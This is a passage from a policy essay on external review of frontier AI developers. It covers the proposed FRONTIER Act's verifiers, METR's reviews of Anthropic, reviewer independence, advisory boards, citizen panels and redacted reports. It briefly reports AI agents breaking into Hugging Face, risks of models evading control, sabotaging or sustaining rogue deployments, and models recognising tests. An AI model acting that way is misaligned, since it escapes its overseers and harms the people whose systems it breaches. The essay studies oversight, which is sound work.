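- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer had made them
- how its methods would keep pace with new models
- its subcontractors and the qualifications of the people doing the work

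Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular risks can advise on the decision. These requirements are hard to meet in a field without settled methods, and an Under Secretary who applied them strictly might license nobody. Very large developers would then have no IVO assessments, because the duty starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on the work.

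An IVO would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only inside the company. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight (for example, by launching a cyberattack), or evading control.

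IVOs may have trouble applying the benefits half of that standard. An IVO can test how much a model helps a novice with a pathogen, but no safety test measures how much good the model will do. So two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the developer had met the standard.

The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access.

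Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers, likes that the bill sets a public standard but lets competing organisations improve their methods. The industry was less enthusiastic about the June draft that the bill grew out of. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

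### What answer the developer would owe

An IVO would report at least every six months. Each report would start a clock:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a version that the government hasn't seen.
2. Within 14 days, the developer sends the IVO a written description of what it has done or intends to do to carry out the recommended corrections.
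3. Within seven days of receiving that, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the key findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline it publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

The bill requires the developer to respond by a quick deadline and lets the reviewer comment on the response. The developer must list actions but doesn't have to give reasons. The bill doesn't say what a developer should write if it thinks a recommendation is mistaken. The developer could presumably describe a different fix, or none, and leave the IVO to judge.

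The public would not see the developer's reply either. The duty to publish covers the IVO's report, which comes before the reply, and the bill exempts material given to the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests. In the ordinary cycle, the Under Secretary would automatically receive only the IVO's opinion of the reply, although regulations could require more.

The rule is stricter when the IVO concludes that new information overturns an earlier assessment. The IVO must then send a supplemental report within seven days, and the developer must respond within another seven. The response also goes to the Under Secretary.

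Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's filter against biological misuse fails too often, and recommends limiting access until the developer fixes it. The developer replies on time that it will study the problem, and the IVO calls this reply inadequate. The developer has still met its duty to respond, and the bill sets no penalty for leaving the filter as it is. Outsiders would learn of the filter's weakness, unless the developer had validly redacted it, but they would not learn of the inadequate reply.

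The government would still have some ways to press the developer. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and could order another assessment to check whether the developer has acted. If the IVO concluded that a model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

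Missing a deadline, denying access or misleading the Under Secretary in the post-assessment report could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. In the ordinary case, where a developer responds on time but fixes too little, the outcome depends almost entirely on rules that the Under Secretary has yet to write.

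### Watching the watchers

For the annual compliance audit, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. A broad reading of the first rule might disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic, since the two run a joint business group.

Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have to follow conflict-of-interest regulations and report their sources of funding and revenue. The regulations would need to specify whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, compromises independence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are and whether there are enough of them.

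The strongest control on an IVO is probably its licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if the IVO loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or models it verified fail the safety standard. In the last case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't carry out. This rewards IVOs for putting uncomfortable findings in writing, but it may also encourage long lists of defensive recommendations, which would make the important ones harder to spot.

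However, two other features of the bill could make IVOs less rigorous. The developer chooses its IVO, so one known for being strict could lose clients. The bill also shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might take the work without that shield, but it means that an IVO that was merely careless has little to fear from victims' lawsuits.

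### The instruments compared

The table treats the FRONTIER Act's two reviews separately, because only one of them calls for an answer.

| Instrument | Who reviews? | What do they review? | What access do they get? | What does the public get? | What answer does the developer owe? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code of Practice** (in force for signatories) | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The model's systemic risks | Adequate access to the model | A summary of the Model Report, where necessary | None to evaluators; must answer the Commission | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
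| **California SB 53** (in force) | Nobody has to | Nothing compulsory | None | The framework, and how far outsiders took part | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Nobody has to | Nothing compulsory | None | Much the same as in California | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from January 2028) | An independent third party, yearly | Compliance with the developer's framework | Check the act | The framework; check the act for the audit | Check the act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
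| **FRONTIER Act, compliance audit** (proposed) | An independent third party, yearly | Compliance with the developer's framework | Records, staff and systems, unredacted | A summary and a redacted report | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| **FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment** (proposed) | A licensed IVO, at least every six months | Whether safeguards and governance are adequate | Records, staff and systems, unredacted | A summary and a redacted report, but not the reply | A list of actions, to the IVO, within 14 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

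### The bill's effect on state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be federalised (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

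The bar on state laws has no delayed start, but companies would have at least a year before they had to publish a federal framework or undergo a compliance audit. California's framework rule could therefore lapse before the federal replacement applied, although a state might argue that the word "new" exempts existing laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would displace state safeguards and give whistleblowers no route to report violations. The lack of a reporting route also weakens the audits, since employees often know what an auditor should ask to see. AVERI's Purser was more favourable, calling the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. She cited its narrower limits on state law and its auditing provisions as reasons for confidence.

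### Progress in Congress since July

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

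After the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the bill's authors began to differ over it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would displace only weaker state laws, making federal law a minimum standard. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that no bill text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

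This bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so someone will probably have to reintroduce it. Illinois's audit duty is more likely to survive under Trahan's outline than under the July text. Any bill also needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The Associated Press reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged "self-policing".

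There are also rival proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine a covered model for up to 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before deploying the model.

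Gottheimer's bill goes well beyond a duty to respond, because a developer with a good objection could not simply state it and proceed. He prefers the NSA because, in his view, outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The bill also allows for the government running short of capacity, by letting the developer deploy if the agency misses its deadline.

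## Choosing expert reviewers, advisory boards and community panels

In March 2026, reviewers at METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines, over 23 pages, whether the evidence supports that conclusion. Whether the risk is worth taking is a separate question. METR's staff know more than almost anyone about how AI agents behave, but that expertise gives them no special authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf.

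A panel of ordinary people could reasonably take up that question. A standing advisory board could ask a year later whether Anthropic had done what METR recommended. Anyone setting up a review should therefore decide what they want to know before choosing who will conduct it.

### What each group can judge

Experts are best at testing whether evidence supports a claim. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a survey of its own staff. The company reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. METR's reviewers checked this against the model's system card and found that five participants had first answered differently. Three had thought it likely, and two had thought the model could already do it. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which METR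 thought might have put pressure on them.

In another review that spring, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Most people can understand these problems once someone points them out, but finding them takes experience.

Members of the public can judge how much risk to accept for a given benefit, and whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who gain. They can also judge how much proof to demand, which is only partly a technical question. Testing a model can't settle, for example, which side should carry the burden of proof. The LessWrong essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluators assume companies may carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, and argues that companies should instead have to prove that their work won't kill everyone.

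An advisory board's main advantage over experts on short contracts is that it can follow up on its earlier warnings. A board that meets every quarter can ask in October what the company did about a warning it gave in March. But members who stay for years may grow fond of the company, or come to see its past decisions as partly their own.

### Testing an expert's independence

The obvious test of a reviewer's independence is whether AI companies pay it. METR takes no payment from them for its work and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individuals, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and staff of the trading firm Jane Street. A small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments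 in six months.

METR's free use of the companies' models is more of a problem. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A financial auditor has to see a client's books, but doesn't need free software from the client for its other work. METR could address this fairly easily by publishing what each company's tokens would have cost.

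METR could also say more about its donors. The research group Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount. Its *Support us* shows, for example, a $22.7 million grant from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR names its main donors on its "About" page but gives no amounts there, so a reader can't tell how much losing one of them would hurt METR. Some of the detail may be confidential, since METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding and relationships with AI companies among the subjects that its staff sort into six levels of secrecy.

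Refusing fees also has a drawback, because it leaves reviewers dependent on philanthropy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports an evaluation industry modelled on larger, established ones, and in most of those the client pays. A fee does less harm if the parties fix it in advance and the client can't withhold it after reading the findings.

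Equity needs a separate check, because a reviewer who takes no fee may still own shares. Under MIT's rules for researchers (2017), equity includes stock, options, warrants and any other ownership interest, including one that depends on a future event. Such contingent interests matter at young companies, where people often hold rights to shares they don't yet own. The rules define family as a spouse or domestic partner and dependent children, so a brother's stock options would not count as a family holding.

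Checks on a donor-funded reviewer should include its donors' own financial interests. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. There is no sign that either man has influenced a review. But METR's stated policy for donors bans donations from employees of AI companies and does not mention investors in those companies. Anyone relying on METR's judgement of Anthropic should check how its full conflict-of-interest policy treats donors who have invested in the company. METR promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict it has not managed to mitigate.

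A good model for disclosing personal ties is the list that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) required from staff who investigated grants. They had to name relevant family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they had mentored, and update the list every year. Many AI reviewers would have long lists; METR's founder, for example, worked at two of the companies METR assesses.

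The LessWrong essay considers such ties damning, and notes that people who once shared a house later led Anthropic, safety work at the US government's AI institute, and a large funder. One reader replied that they had shared the house nine years earlier, and that the essay should point to a decision this had affected. Another answered that evaluators and developers still belong to one social circle with similar beliefs. The second reader's concern holds even if nobody has done anything wrong, because people who share assumptions tend to miss the same things.

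METR also has an intellectual tie. It prototyped the approach that many developers' safety frameworks are now based on, which is to match safeguards to measured capabilities. It can still check a claim about a survey, but someone else should judge whether the frameworks are a good idea.

Dependence on future access is probably METR's biggest weakness. A useful test of such dependence is what a reviewer would lose next year by publishing something the company hates. METR could lose early access to models, free tokens and, at Anthropic, access much like an employee's. In its assessment of four companies, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It had unusually good information for such a comparison, and the public would have liked to see one.

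METR's terms with developers have improved. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic could veto publication, although its check only led METR to reword one minor issue. The four companies had no right to approve METR's later joint report. One reader of the joint report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may be less true now that developers have promised at the White House to use external auditors, because a company that drops METR would struggle to find a replacement.

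Anthropic chooses METR as its reviewer, subject to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. Even without a fee, METR therefore has much the same reason to be agreeable as a verifier that a developer picks under the FRONTIER Act. It would be safer for the trust or a regulator to pick from a list of qualified reviewers and appoint them for several reports at once.

METR does well on payment but less well on access and appointment. In both of the reviews it published in spring 2026, METR found serious faults in Anthropic's argument but agreed with the main conclusion, relying partly on what had happened since the model's release. It said it would have been less confident about sabotage if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to use that evidence, but outsiders still have little means of telling whether a favourable verdict reflects a safe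 model or a lenient reviewer.

### A government reviewer

The UK AI Security Institute meets some criteria for independence that METR has difficulty meeting. Taxpayers fund it, ministers answer for it, and a developer can't replace its leadership, so it would survive a dispute with any one company. Its staff are civil servants, who must declare their interests.

But it has relied on developers to share their models voluntarily, so it could also lose access if it upsets them. It recruits from them too. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

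The institute has a conflict of interest that METR doesn't, because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. On 14 February 2025 the department gave the institute its present name and announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. An official with a damaging finding about either company would be reporting it to a department that had recently made an agreement with that company.

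The two reviewers are also linked, because METR lists the institute as a donor and a partner. A developer that cites favourable opinions from both has had two checks, but they are not fully independent of each other.

### Too few reviewers

All these tests shrink an already small pool of candidates. A strict ban on people who have worked for a developer would exclude METR's founder and the institute's chief scientist, and with them much of the practical knowledge of how frontier models are built. Financial regulators hire from Wall Street because they need similar knowledge of their industry. A more workable rule would bar people from reviewing a recent employer and make them disclose older ties.

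Talent is a bigger constraint than money. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the problem was talent, according to Business Standard. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. At that maximum, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, four times METR's staff.

Demand for reviewers could grow quickly. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. That comes to four reviews a year for each developer, or 20 for five developers. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026, all of which covered Anthropic's reports.

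Slow reviews are also a problem. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks after the report came out. METR may have had good reasons for the delay, but Anthropic's policy would allow 30 days for a compulsory review.

Irwin quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, as saying that very few people can answer either the technical questions or those about companies' internal governance. But different people can handle each kind of question. A statistician who has never trained a model could have spotted the problems with Anthropic's survey, and an experienced bank auditor could check who signed off a release. Mixed teams would leave the scarce AI specialists free for work only they can do.

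Governments could also fill the gap temporarily. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill. Jacobs says the government would do some of the work under the bill while private verifiers build up their capacity.

### Advisory boards

Companies set up advisory boards more readily than they submit to reviews, partly because a board usually can't bind them. The table shows, for five such bodies, what the members saw, whether they could publish, and whether the company owed them an answer. The OpenAI committee is part of the company's governing board and has real power, so it serves as a contrast.

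| Body | What did it see? | Could it publish? | Did the company owe it an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's AI ethics council** (2019) | Nothing, because it never met | Google planned to publish a summary | No |
| **DeepMind Health's independent reviewers** (2016–2018) | The company's health work, and audits they commissioned | Yes, every year | No formal duty |
| **Axon's AI ethics board** (from 2018; most members left in 2022) | Products in development, but one crucial plan only late | Yes | No, though Axon sometimes gave one |
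| **OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee** (independent since 2024) | Safety evaluations of major releases | No regular public report | It can delay a release |
| **OpenAI's council on well-being** (2025) | Questions about how AI affects users' mental health | OpenAI made no promise to publish its advice | No |

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council had eight members and was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

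The council had a deeper problem than the row over James that people remember. Google had not explained publicly why it chose these eight people or what they could do if they disagreed with the company. The members also would not have learned much about Google's products from four meetings a year. A company that wants a politically mixed board should publish its selection criteria before it names any members, so that critics can argue about the criteria first.

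Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a much better board. In 2019 its members advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon publicly agreed. In spring 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones to stop school shootings, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. His announcement followed a shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in which a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers. Within days Smith paused the project and nine board members resigned.

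So the board affected the outcome mostly by resigning publicly, which it could do only once. Axon later created a new advisory council with different members. If the company had been required to answer the 8–4 vote in writing before pursuing the idea further, the members might have learned of the school plan while they could still change it.

DeepMind's review panel had money for audits and freedom to publish, and it produced two annual reports on the company's work with British hospitals. The panel still ended after DeepMind announced in November 2018 that its health team would move to Google. A mandate for a standing board should specify what happens to the board when the company reorganises.

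Most of the boards that AI developers have set up since then deal with narrower subjects. When OpenAI announced its eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, it said that it remains responsible for its own decisions. Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, set up in August 2025, advises on government use of AI and includes former senators and officials. Meta's Oversight Board rules on content moderation. None of these bodies appears to have published a review of a developer's risk report.

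OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to doing that work. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The company briefs the committee on safety evaluations, and the committee can hold back a model until the company has dealt with its concerns. Outsiders rarely learn what those concerns are, so if the committee never delays a release, the public can't tell whether it is satisfied or weak.

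### Community panels

A community panel gathers the considered views of people who are not experts. Organisers choose members at random or select them to represent the people affected, then brief them and give them time to discuss the issue. Surveys are cheaper and reach more people, but participants usually answer without hearing evidence or each other's views. Organisers have used both methods to consult people about AI.

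| Exercise | Who took part? | Time and briefing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK juries on explaining AI decisions** (2019) | Two juries of 18 people | Five days each, with expert witnesses | Informed the data regulator's guidance |
| **Anthropic's public constitution** (2023) | About 1,000 US adults | Online voting, no expert hearings | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
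| **Meta's forum on chatbots** (2023) | 1,545 people in four countries | Online group discussions, with briefing papers and experts | Published results; no clear change to a product |
| **Belgian citizens' panel on AI** (2024) | 60 people, by lot | Three weekends, with experts | Recommendations to European policymakers |
| **OpenAI's survey on model behaviour** (2025) | About 1,000 people worldwide | Individual ratings of model answers | Some changes to its rules for models |

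The British juries show that members of the public can weigh trade-offs that technical expertise alone can't settle. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute asked them when an AI system should explain its decisions if explaining made it less accurate. For medical diagnosis, the jurors mostly preferred accuracy. They cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice, where a person might want to challenge the result.

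Anthropic ran its exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Participants voted on rules for how an AI should behave and could propose their own, which produced 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic then trained a test model on the most widely supported rules. About half the content of those rules overlapped with the company's own list, and the test model showed less social bias without losing ability in language or mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its public models, a small effect but one that outsiders can trace.

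OpenAI's survey came closer to a proper reply. The company compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested and explained why it left others out. But OpenAI also picked the questions, and none was about whether a model was safe enough to release.

These panels and surveys end when the project does. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council in Alaska is a better model for a standing arrangement. Residents formed it after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil there in 1989. Towns, Alaska Native groups, fishing organisations and others choose its directors. A 1990 contract requires Alyeska, which runs the local oil terminal, to fund the council for as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The funding started at $2 million a year.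 The council has its own staff and commissions its own research. It pressed for two tugs to escort every loaded tanker, and in 2010 Congress extended the two-tug requirement to tankers with double hulls.

The council is arguably more independent than METR in how its members are appointed and how secure its future access is, even though it takes company money and METR refuses to. Alyeska doesn't choose the directors and can't stop paying because it dislikes a report. The arrangement also lets local people hire experts, so they don't have to accept the company's account of the science.

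No community panel appears to have reviewed a frontier developer's safety report as of December 2026. One could start from a report that experts had already checked, so that its members wouldn't have to argue about survey methods. Suppose 40 people, drawn by lot, meet for four days. They hear from the developer, from the external reviewer and from at least one critic who thinks the company should stop. They could then answer questions such as these:

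- The developer and its reviewer agree that the risk is "very low but not negligible". What benefits, if any, would justify running it?
- Who would gain from this model, who would be harmed if the developer is wrong, and did those people have any say?
- The reviewer accepts the conclusion but calls the evidence inadequate. Should the company wait for better evidence before it releases the next model?
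- What would the company have to tell the public before you would trust its judgement?

Members of a community panel would not need to see dangerous biological details or trade secrets, which makes a panel easier to arrange than an expert review. Choosing its members is harder. A panel on an oil terminal can be drawn from people who live nearby, but a catastrophe caused by AI could affect anyone, and a panel of 40 Californians has no obvious right to accept that risk for people in Kenya. Several panels in different countries could consider the same report, and if they disagreed, the developer would at least know who objects and why. Someone other than the developer should run the lottery that selects members and write their briefing, because both can strongly influence the panel's answer.

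## Giving reviewers access and deciding what may be published

Even an independent expert can check only what the developer lets her see. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's own policy treats a doubling as a threshold, so the difference between the two versions mattered, but readers of the public one could not have detected it.

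### Six levels of access

| What the reviewer gets | What she can check | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Public text** | Whether the argument holds together and fits other public evidence | That the company left out nothing important |
| **Unredacted report** | Whether the public version gives a fair picture | That the figures are accurate |
| **Data and logs** | Whether the figures follow from the records | That the records are complete |
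| **Staff interviews** | How people do the work, and what the records miss | That staff know the answer and speak freely |
| **Internal models** | How a model behaves in tests she chooses | That it behaves the same way outside the tests |
| **A place inside the company** | Whether daily practice matches the documents | That the areas still closed to her hold no surprises |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments still use only public information and products. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

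More data can change a reviewer's conclusions as well as confirm them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models contradict the argument that its progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who had scores only for public models could still make that argument. But reviewers can be misled when they have only some of the data. When METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down, its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident that it had reached the right answer.

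Interviews are better for deciding what to investigate than for measuring anything. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because people can do their own tasks much faster without speeding up the whole company by the same factor. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews, since few employees will criticise a safeguard in front of the manager responsible for it.

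A reviewer with access to an internal model can run her own tests instead of relying on the developer's. If she also gets the raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, she may be able to tell a mistake from a deliberate act. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo does this kind of testing and would benefit from the access, but models that can recognise a test do make such claims harder to verify.

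Testing a model also doesn't show how it came to behave as it does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR proposed letting outside investigators of serious incidents run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Reviewers working inside a company can still have limited access. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the scope excluded earlier episodes during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and fixes. An agreement on access should therefore state the period, subjects and records it covers, because the term "on-site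 access" does not specify them.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors take less for granted, including what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation. At lower levels, they can mainly describe the properties of a particular system.

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The proposal recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers, meaning those no more than about a year behind the most advanced.
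- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 goes further still, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

So no audit available today can rule out that a determined developer has fooled the auditor. METR said much the same of its 2025 review, and under the AALs every auditor would have to make that admission in a standard form.

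A level describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. A developer could pass an AAL-1 audit and fail an AAL-2 audit of the same safeguards because the second auditor saw more. Companies might misleadingly advertise the level as a safety grade.

The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, which carry out or promote outside assessment, so their wish for more of it isn't surprising. But they also ask for limits on auditors, such as cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. To protect secrets, they suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on company premises, or having an AI system summarise what auditors can't see. The AI's summaries would themselves need checking, especially if the developer supplied the AI.

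They also want audit conclusions to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows why, since it covered the four weeks to 16 March 2026 and came out in May, when METR already expected that agents' ability to sustain a rogue deployment would grow substantially within months.

### What four companies agreed to

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and details of how each company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the joint public report.

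The companies saw a draft of the joint report one week before publication, but their approval was not required. METR made small changes for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. A company could therefore keep evidence out of the report but could not change the conclusion METR drew from that evidence.

The arrangement had two weaknesses. Companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Its statement that nothing else important was missing is useful, but readers had no list of redactions to check it against.

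The other weakness was that companies could leave silently, so readers can't tell whether four companies started or five. The companies with the most to hide also had the most reason to leave, so a finished report might make the industry look safer than it is. METR may have needed to offer this option to get anyone to take part in a pilot. In a second round, it could announce the participants at the start, so that companies could still leave but readers would know they had.

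### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic opened far more of its records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's time.

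METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, the volume of code written, and spending on AI agents. It held about 15 interviews on topics that were agreed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers spent much of their time collecting data, analysing it and giving feedback. Their help probably improved the work, but it also meant that METR learned the subject from employees of the company it was assessing. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

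METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

- Scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before it (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8). At that pace, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before.
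- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not. The direction is fairly clear, but the benchmark figures alone don't establish a doubling, so the rest of the evidence matters a lot.

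METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the public version. Anthropic kept METR's main conclusions but removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

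METR conceded that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, in a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* carries in German. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within the team over that judgement, and METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

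### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied the same day in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote. He said Anthropic had withheld exactly what was driving the speed-up because it was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

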